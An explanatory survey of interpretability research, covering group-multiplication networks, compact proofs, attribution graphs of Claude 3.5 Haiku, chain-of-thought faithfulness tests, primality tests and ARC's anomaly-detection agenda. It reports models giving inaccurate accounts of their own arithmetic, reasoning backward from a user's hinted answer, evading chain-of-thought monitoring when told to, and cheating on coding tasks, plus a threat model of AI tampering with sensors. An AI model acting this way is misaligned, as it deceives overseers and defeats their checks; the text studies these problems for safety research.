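Each side had evidence from inside the network. Chughtai and colleagues had found that every neuron's weights were combinations of the entries of one irreducible representation. Nanda and colleagues had also supported the Clock, the special case for clock faces, with *ablations*, which remove parts of a network to see what stops working. Stander and colleagues made a series of changes to networks trained on the 120 rearrangements, and the results matched their account's predictions.

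Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0, so a network trained on it can't be using the coset procedure.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, 120 rearrangements | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
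| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace max(0, x) with the absolute value of x | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also made both kinds of network more confident in their correct answers. Wu and colleagues can explain this without cosets. The function max(0, x) is half of x plus half of the absolute value of x, and in the networks they studied the x terms cancel out. Using the absolute value alone therefore roughly doubles the signal.

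The success of these interventions was only weak evidence for the coset account, because a network that couldn't have been using cosets gave the same pattern. A different result could have been strong evidence against the account. The interchange interventions on the XOR networks had a similar weakness. The ablations that supported the Clock may have it too, if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the disc.

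### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The triangle shows how the matrix and coset accounts can both be true. Each of the six matrices sends every corner to a corner. Suppose a neuron's weight for x is the horizontal position of corner 3 after x moves it. We can calculate this position from the entries of x's matrix, as the matrix account says. It also depends only on where corner 3 lands, so it is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that weights have both properties exactly when they have this form for some set of points that the matrices permute, not necessarily the corners of a triangle.

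Unlike Clock and Pizza, which are different computations, the matrix and coset accounts were partial descriptions of the same computation. Both accounts left out how the neurons work together. In the networks that Wu and colleagues understood best, every ordered pair of points in the set had at least one neuron, and all the neurons measured positions along the same direction.

This explains why networks trained on the 120 rearrangements learned one of the two irreducible representations made of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. Chughtai and his co-authors had noticed the difference but not explained it. The smallest suitable set for the common representation has five points, which takes 25 neurons, while the smallest for the rare one has ten points, which takes 100.

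### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a method that Jason Gross and others had introduced earlier in 2024, which turns an explanation into a *compact proof*. They write a program, the *verifier*, that takes the network's weights and an explanation of them and outputs a percentage. This percentage must never exceed the network's real accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A verifier that always outputs 0 meets this requirement but is useless. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements gives the exact accuracy but needs no explanation. A good explanation should let a verifier get close to the exact figure with less computation.

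Their verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed procedure exactly. It calculates how far the right answer leads every other answer there, then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points. If its score in the real network can be at most 3 points lower, and any other answer's at most 4 points higher, the real network must still choose it. The verifier counts the inputs for which the right answer is guaranteed to stay ahead.

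The proof saves work by using a symmetry of the idealised network, in which the score of z depends only on the product x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The correct answer's lead is therefore the same for every input, so a single run establishes it for all 14,400. For a network with m neurons and a group of n elements, testing every input takes time proportional to m × n³, while the proof takes time proportional to m × n².

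Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the 120 rearrangements and computed the bounds.

| Verifier | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. On inspection, the researchers found that a different 45 networks departed from their explanation, because the neurons measured along different directions or some pairs of points had no neuron. The average guarantee among the other 55 was 91.7 percent. The failed proofs had led the researchers to differences that the older descriptions did not capture, since all 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's teams reported.

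The coset explanation did produce an idealised network that gave the right answer the highest score, but the possible difference between its scores and the real network's was always larger than that answer's lead. The matrix explanation treats the max(0, x) steps as a black box. Wu and colleagues could get no useful bound from these earlier explanations alone, but they don't conclude that the explanations are false. Writing a verifier requires turning an informal explanation into precise assumptions, and one overcautious choice can reduce the guarantee to zero. A useless bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight bound would be strong evidence for it.

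Compact proofs also offer some protection against the flexible maps that matched algorithms to networks by storing the answers. A verifier has to check stored answers, and checking them one at a time would take as much computation as testing every input. But the method doesn't guarantee a single best explanation, because two different explanations could lead to equally good bounds with the same amount of computation.

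### Proofs for larger models

In these experiments, people had to write a proof for each task by hand, which is impractical for a language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this work using a *crosscoder*, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations, across many layers at once, as sums of recurring patterns called *features*. A general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would work on any model that has a crosscoder.

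So far the errors are too large. The recipe limits the error after each layer by

K × (error before the layer) + (new error),

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 10, an error of 0.01 could grow to 100 in four layers. New errors arise because the proof handles features one at a time, while neurons respond to them jointly. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs max(0, 1), which is 1. Treated separately, the two features would give 3 + 0.

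The researchers reduced this second problem by training crosscoders so that one feature dominates at each neuron. In a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30 to 60 percent, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of the middle layer preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. The bounds are then useful for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

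## A language model that adds 36 and 59 and then explains how

An examiner can ask a language model how it found an answer, which isn't possible with a network trained only on modular addition. If the model described its own steps accurately, the description would be a checkpoint that takes very little work, because nobody would have to search the activations for the right implementation map.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation of how it added two numbers with what they found inside it. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024 made by Anthropic, where they work. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

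The researchers found two parallel paths inside the model. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "near 92". The other used only the last digits, combining a 6 and a 9 into "ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. None of the steps they describe carries a 1. This method doesn't need to, because if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the correct last digit is the true sum.

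Carrying and the two-path method are weakly equivalent, since both give the right sum. They are not strongly equivalent, because carrying has to finish the ones column before it can finish the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its answers, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Even an accurate explanation would therefore have been weak evidence of how the model adds, because a model trained on enough arithmetic lessons would probably say that it carries the 1 whether or not it does.

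### How an attribution graph traces the sum

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, therefore describes a substitute model that is easier to interpret. It keeps the original model's attention layers but replaces its layers of neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network of features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the original layers' outputs and penalises it for using many features at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

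To study a particular prompt, they adjust the substitute in two ways. They fix the attention to the pattern it had in the original model, and they add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the neurons it replaced. The substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Each feature's input has also become a simple sum:

input to feature t = sum, over everything earlier that feeds t, of (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

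If a feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to another feature is 2, it contributes 6 to that feature. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

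Addition suits the method because the researchers can run the model on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature is active. One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call it a *lookup-table* feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table.

They also show why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose one feature tried to detect every sum equal to 5, and its input was a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Then

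input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4),

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If the feature responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5.

### Changing the digits

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time. When they did this to the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path collapsed, the estimate near 92 mostly remained, and the model answered 98, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 in 59, the model answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading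 much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

The answer of 98 does not by itself show that the model uses two paths, because a model that carried digits would also give 98 if the 6 in 36 became a 9 (39 + 59 = 98). The better evidence is that the researchers could disrupt either path without much effect on the other.

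A sharper test would give the model 39 + 59 and change the first 9 to a 0, but only in the last-digit path. If the model carries, the answer should be 89, because 0 + 9 leaves nothing to carry. If it instead combines a last digit with a separate estimate near 98, the answer should be 99.

Lindsey and colleagues showed that the lookup feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The label "adds a 6 and a 9" therefore predicted the feature's effect even in text that doesn't look like a sum.

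### What the substitute leaves out

The substitute is much less accurate without its corrections. Ameisen and colleagues tested an uncorrected substitute for an 18-layer research model, using prompts on which the model gave the correct next token the highest probability, but below 80 percent. The substitute predicted the same token as the model about half the time. For Haiku, the transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

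In an attribution graph, the corrections appear as *error nodes*, which influence later features but have no inputs and no interpretation. In one example, Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graph has another gap because the attention is held fixed. It can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. For example, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer back to the B in the question but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

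The substitute may also reach the right result by different steps. For a question about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph omits that process. More generally, the substitute and the original responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but their responses diverged over later layers.

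Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations have since replicated and extended work with attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research.

Because of these gaps, the error nodes could still contain a weak path that carries the 1 in 36 + 59. That wouldn't be surprising, since Haiku often runs several mechanisms at once. But interfering with the two known paths changed the answer, so the model's explanation was at best seriously incomplete.

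### A helix or a bag of heuristics

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different account of how language models add. It reports that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have between six and eight billion weights, represent a number as a point on a generalised *helix*, a shape that circles while moving steadily in one direction. One coordinate grows with the number, and the others place it on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 36 has the same position as 46.

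To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the model's state at that number with the state the helix implies for the right one. They then measured how much the correct answer's score rose. Inserting the model's actual state for the right number raised the score by 8.34. The helix, which needs only nine quantities for each number, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order was not causally relevant, which suggests that the helix isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

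Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that the models add with the Clock, the angle-adding procedure from modular addition. In GPT-J, attention brings the two helices together at the equals sign, the next layers of neurons build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They consider the sum's helix compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. But the helix is better evidence of how the models store the sum than of how they compute it, because a model that computed the sum another way and then stored it in its usual format for numbers would have the same helix in the same place.

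Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many separate rules of thumb, each implemented by particular neurons, rather than by using a single algorithm. For instance, one neuron strongly promotes the tokens "5", "05" and "005", and they classify it partly as a detector of results between 4 and 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark followed their choice of models, so differences between models probably don't explain why the two papers disagree.

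Some of it may come from describing the same neurons in different terms. Suppose a neuron reads the circle that repeats every 10 and computes

cos(2π(n − 6)/10).

This equals 1 when n ends in 6, about 0.81 when n ends in 5 or 7, and less for every other digit. If the neuron is active only when this value is above 0.9, it detects numbers ending in 6. Researchers could call that a rule of thumb or a reading from a circle, and both descriptions would be right. The matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication overlapped similarly.

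Ameisen and colleagues think both accounts are largely compatible with their own. The features they found match many of Nikankin's heuristics, and they describe the two paths as high- and low-precision versions of the calculation on circles. But some of Haiku's features, such as those for sums beginning with 9, don't have a simple description in terms of circles. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably store more about numbers than the helix captures.

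The remaining disagreement is over whether one procedure handles every pair of numbers or a patchwork of rules does. An examiner might test this by moving a number's position on a circle to a point between two digits. A procedure that rotates smoothly should move the result by the same amount, whereas a table of digit pairs should make the result jump from one entry to the next, although neurons that respond gradually could blur the jump. None of the three accounts includes the carried 1 from Haiku's explanation.

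### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. Haiku wrote "95" before the explanation, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, called a *chain of thought*, and their answers can depend on it but don't have to.

An examiner can test whether a model uses its written steps by editing them. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 408, adds 5 and answers 413. The examiner changes 408 to 418 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 423, it is using the written number, but if it still answers 413, it has the result from somewhere else. This is an interchange intervention on words instead of activations. An explanation written after the answer always fails this test, because editing it can't change an answer the model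 has already given.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the written steps show how the model reached them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. The prompt mentioned that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the attribution graph, it had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. Changing the written 0.8 might well have changed the final answer, so the editing test could have made this reasoning look sound.

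The researchers exposed the problem with a different intervention, in which they changed the answer that the user claimed to have found. Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new answer. When they did the same with a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, the model always computed the square root of 64 as 8, whatever answer the user suggested.

Editing the written reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it, and changing the hint shows whether the reasoning depends on something it doesn't mention. Neither test requires access to the model's activations, but the second works only if the examiner thinks of the right hint to change. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples were somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find.

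### How much written reasoning reveals in 2026

OpenAI runs hint tests like this on a larger scale. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released on September 3, describes evaluations in which researchers add something to a task, such as a hint. A second model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the addition influenced the answer. In other evaluations, the second model has to identify the steps Astra took to solve a problem, or detect when Astra cheated on a coding task. The score reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

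Astra's written reasoning scored lower than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes less and more often leaves the reasoning empty or nearly empty. When both models write at length, most of the gap disappears, but not all of it. On one set of health questions, the added material shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent, much as Haiku's did for the cosine. But Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the material more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed admissions that Astra made to the user.

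Astra can also do much more without written reasoning, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the usual argument for trusting a chain of thought, which is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. As models solve harder problems without doing so, there are fewer tasks for which an examiner can assume the text was necessary.

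Astra is also better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. It could also write as if it were reasoning about a different question. This shows that the text can vary a great deal while the model still works on the problem, though following an instruction is different from concealing something unprompted. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded.

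OpenAI made these measurements on its own models, and some of the results are reassuring. It found no sign that Astra can hide the working for a problem inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought. Reading activations is an obvious candidate, but attribution graphs gave useful results for only about a quarter of prompts on a much smaller model.

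Changes in model architecture could make the written record even less informative. Fortune (2026) reported on Astra's use of *looped transformers*, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing a token. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning steps were readable. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and it is still investigating what does.

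## Primes, Carmichael numbers and differences that are costly to detect

An examiner can have all the information about a system and still lack the computing time to draw the right conclusion from it. For example, a number's digits determine whether it is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself), but finding the answer can take a long time. The obvious method, trying every possible divisor up to the number's square root, takes at most 22 divisions for 561 but would take about 10^300 for a 600-digit number.

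Computer scientists call a method *efficient* if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Trial division isn't efficient, because every two extra digits multiply the work by ten.

### A test that primes and some other numbers pass

The Fermat test is efficient but not always right. It tests a number n by picking a random whole number a between 1 and n − 1 and dividing a^n by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes. For example, 7 passes with a = 2, because 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The number 15 fails with a = 2, because 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

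The powers get very large, but nobody has to write them out. To find the remainder of 2^561, the examiner can go through the exponents

1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 70, 140, 280, 561,

keeping only the remainder each time. Each exponent is double the one before, or one more than double, so each step takes one squaring and sometimes a further multiplication by 2. The whole calculation takes twelve multiplications.

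Some numbers that aren't prime pass for particular values of a. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, but it passes when a is 2 and fails when a is 3. Trying a few random values of a usually exposes such numbers. The exceptions are *Carmichael numbers*, which aren't prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

The number 561 passes because, if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So a^2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, as does a^10 when divided by 11 and a^16 when divided by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. (If one of the primes does divide a, it also divides a^561, so the remainders still match.) Therefore a^561 − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by their product, 561.

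In general, a number n above 1 passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n, and no prime divides n twice. The number 9 shows why the second condition is needed. It meets the first, because its only prime factor is 3 and 3 − 1 divides 9 − 1, but it fails the test because 2^9 leaves remainder 8, not 2, when divided by 9. A prime meets both conditions trivially because its only prime factor is itself, whereas a Carmichael number is a product of several distinct primes, and p − 1 happens to divide n − 1 for each of them.

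### A checkpoint inside the calculation

The Miller–Rabin test tells primes and Carmichael numbers apart by looking at remainders that the Fermat test computes along the way. It starts by halving n − 1 until the result is odd. For 561, halving 560 gives 280, 140, 70 and 35. The examiner then computes 2^35 modulo 561 and squares it repeatedly. The prime 113 is a useful comparison because 112 can also be halved four times.

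| | Start | Squared once | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113, from 2^7 | 15 | 112 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 561, from 2^35 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows end in 1, but the number just before the first 1 is n − 1, or 112, for 113, and 67, the remainder of 2^140, for 561. The 67 shows that 561 is not prime. If n is prime and x^2 leaves remainder 1 on division by n, then n divides x^2 − 1, which is (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so x must leave remainder 1 or n − 1. For 561, x is 67 and the product is 66 × 68, or 8 × 561. The product is divisible by 561 although neither factor is, because 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and 3 and 11 divide 66 while 17 divides 68.

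Of the 560 possible values of a, 550 show that 561 isn't prime. For 310 of them, including 2, the number just before the first 1 is not 560. The other 240 share a factor with 561, so their rows never reach 1, whereas a prime's row always does. For any odd number above 1 that isn't prime, at least three-quarters of the values show that it isn't, so the chance that such a number passes the test for twenty randomly chosen values is less than one in a trillion.

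This checkpoint succeeds because an intermediate state separates the two kinds of number with almost no extra computation, even though the final output is the same for both. But the examiner has to know what to look for, since someone who didn't know that 67 can't be a square root of 1 for a prime would have no reason to object to it.

### Predictions that look good for different reasons

Paul Christiano discusses the Fermat test in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded that works on the theory of AI safety. He was looking for a result with two distinct causes that no efficient test can tell apart, and primality was the closest example he could find.

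He is concerned with AI systems that predict what sensors will show. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a diamond in a vault with cameras pointing at it, and a system that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will record. Suppose a planner keeps any action that the system predicts will lead to images of the diamond in its place. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it while the cameras show a false picture. In the analogy, a prediction that the cameras will show the diamond in place corresponds to passing the Fermat test, a safe diamond to a prime, and tampering with the cameras to a Carmichael number.

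Carmichael numbers are rare. There are 168 primes below 1,000 but only one Carmichael number, 561. But a search can pick out the rare case. Suppose a program looks for a prime between 4 and 1,000 whose digits add up to a multiple of 3, and uses the Fermat test with every a to recognise primes. Any number with such a digit sum is divisible by 3, so no prime in that range qualifies, and the program will return 561. Similarly, a planner could end up tampering with the sensors if that is easier than doing the task.

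Christiano admits that this would be a very strange situation. The predictor would in some sense not know whether the diamond was safe, and could not answer honestly even if its developers had trained it to. We might call this ignorance rather than misalignment, but he replies that the system would still be producing competent plans that take power away from people, and that "knowledge" is too vague a term for the lack of it to be an excuse.

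### Can an efficient test always tell mechanisms apart?

ARC hoped to look inside the predictor and notice when a good prediction came about in an unusual way, which it calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*. This requires a program that takes an input and identifies which mechanism produced the result. Such a program always exists if running time doesn't matter and the mechanisms are well defined. For primes, trial division would work. The definition of indistinguishability used so far ignores running time, because it assumes that the examiner can work out how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. A claim that someone can tell two computations apart should therefore state how much computation they can do as well as what they can observe. Computation limits even an examiner who can see everything, whereas with the sealed machine the limit was the number of tests.

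ARC's main plan depended on the conjecture that an efficient program can always tell sufficiently different mechanisms apart. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

In the claim's favour, it seems odd for a hidden structure to affect what a computation does without leaving any detectable trace. Christiano also had no clear counterexample. Even primality isn't one, because there are good tests for it.

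But the conjecture covers every possible computation, so it would have consequences for number theory, physics and much else, and such sweeping claims are usually false. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for mathematicians to search for one. Some calculations also detect a structure without displaying it. The Fermat test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Another of Christiano's examples is the determinant, a number calculated from a square table. Suppose two workers need two jobs, and we write a random number in the table wherever a worker can do a job and 0 elsewhere:

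| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | p | q |
| Worker 2 | r | s |

The determinant is ps − qr. The first product is nonzero only if worker 1 can do job 1 and worker 2 can do job 2, and the second only if worker 1 can do job 2 and worker 2 can do job 1. Unless the two products cancel, the determinant is therefore nonzero exactly when some assignment gives each worker a job they can do. For large tables, there are quick ways to calculate the determinant without listing any assignments.

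Christiano's other worry is that a good test may exist without anyone being able to find it. Training could produce a network that uses something like the Fermat test, and no known procedure would turn that into the Miller–Rabin test. Mathematicians knew about the Fermat test long before they found a fast and reliable replacement in the 1970s. A method that could make this improvement automatically, without using any facts about numbers, would be remarkable. He considers describing the better test as a small change to the old one, such as an instruction to randomise certain parts, so that the change is easier to learn than the original test.

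The table of remainders gives some reason for hope. An examiner who recorded these values for many primes might notice that the number before the first 1 is always n − 1, and would then find 67 suspicious without understanding why. But a large network has a huge number of such regularities, and many will break for harmless reasons when circumstances change. One ARC researcher, discussing *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, lists false alarms among the objections that worry him most.

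### Looking inside without an efficient test

If no efficient program can detect sensor tampering, inspecting the predictor's internals won't help, because any workable inspection would itself be such a program. Christiano concludes that interpretability can help if a suitable test exists and developers have no way to reward a model for learning it, but not if no such test exists. He similarly argues that training a model to answer questions honestly can't make it detect tampering efficiently if no model can, however strongly the training rewards honest answers.

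The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on the premise. The Miller–Rabin test works by checking intermediate values in the Fermat calculation, so failing to find a test that works from the outside is no reason to stop looking inside.

Christiano suggests some ways to prevent tampering even if the premise is true. One is to make the sensors so numerous and robust that deceiving them is harder than doing the task. People could use other AI systems to find weaknesses, and treat any avoidable oddity in the records as grounds for rejecting a plan. But he worries that if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a data centre, an AI system that had already taken over could rewrite the records. He would also find it frightening to depend on a balance of physical power against systems that would tamper if they could.

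A less demanding version makes the sensors just robust enough that nobody could deceive them by accident. Any plan that deceived them would then have to come from something that was trying to tamper, and perhaps the part of the system that proposes plans can tell when it is doing this, even if the predictor can't. Christiano regards this last step as the weak point, because a proposer might also find plans that produce good sensor readings without distinguishing those that tamper from those that don't. But he couldn't easily turn the primality example into a case of this kind, which suggests that proposing and predicting may differ in an important way.

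He also considers defining what it means for an AI system to "know" that it is tampering, designing methods that work when the system knows this, and then checking that it does. The fact that a number is prime has little internal structure to understand, whereas a system that predicts a burglary probably has a detailed model of locks, cameras and people. It's hard to see how such a model could fail to distinguish a real diamond from a false image of one. This seems the most convincing reason to doubt that the analogy with primes applies to realistic systems, but it needs evidence about how those systems make their predictions.

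### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The conjecture remains open, and ARC has largely moved on to other questions. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account published by ARC, Michael Winer writes that mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

ARC now concentrates on estimating how often a model will do something unacceptable. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count the failures, but this doesn't work if failures are very rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million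 runs in total, and multiply the results. Random tests would also almost never trigger the parity counter that has a secret 30-symbol string, but someone who inspected its wiring could see that thirty random symbols all have to match, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is derived from the structure of the computation and never assumes that untried inputs behave like tried ones. The term has no formal definition yet. Suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0, but the computation is run on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2^n until there was an explanation that covered the other inputs.

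The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as accurate as sampling for a similar amount of computing, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and may be just as hard for people to read. In a first version of the principle, the explanation could have contained the answer, much as the flexible maps for small networks could store an algorithm's answers. ARC therefore requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, not just for one question.

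The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. This is easy for a single neuron. If its input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate that the average of max(0, x) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without running the neuron. For a whole network, the method tracks averages, variances and more complicated statistics of how neurons vary together.

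With the same amount of computing, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling on networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and 10 to 100 times less on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With roughly the computing needed for 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. That many samples would usually include no such events.

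These networks were untrained, which makes them much easier to analyse than the trained networks people worry about. Training selects weights for what they do, so they no longer behave like random numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest that estimating how trained networks behave will require knowing how training changed the weights. Cryptographers have proved that someone can alter some kinds of model so that no efficient test can distinguish the altered models from unaltered ones, provided certain standard mathematical problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe. Winer thinks that analysing a finished model could be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch training and record each new structure as it appears. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, and the worst case may never arise in practice, but ARC is looking for methods that would work even if it did.

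Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he writes that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. His earlier figure of 20 percent was for a different claim. He thinks the new programme is easier to prove wrong, and that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

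Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of which outcomes count as failures. If a program judges outcomes by the cameras in the vault, it will count the diamond as safe after successful tampering, and the estimated probability of failure will be too low. Winer lists what a model should be aligned to among the parts of the programme that ARC has spent very little time on recently. He says mechanistic anomaly detection would be valuable here, if anyone got it working, because it might distinguish a world that looks good from one that is good.

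## A game agent that sought the coin or the end of the level

Even a complete account of how a system computes its outputs may not show what the system is trying to achieve. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that earned reward more likely. Researchers usually describe an agent's values with a *reward function*, a rule that scores each outcome. The developers choose the reward function for training, but the trained agent may pursue a different goal if that goal would have earned the same rewards.

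*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game that became the standard example. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with lava and monsters in between. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many as they like.

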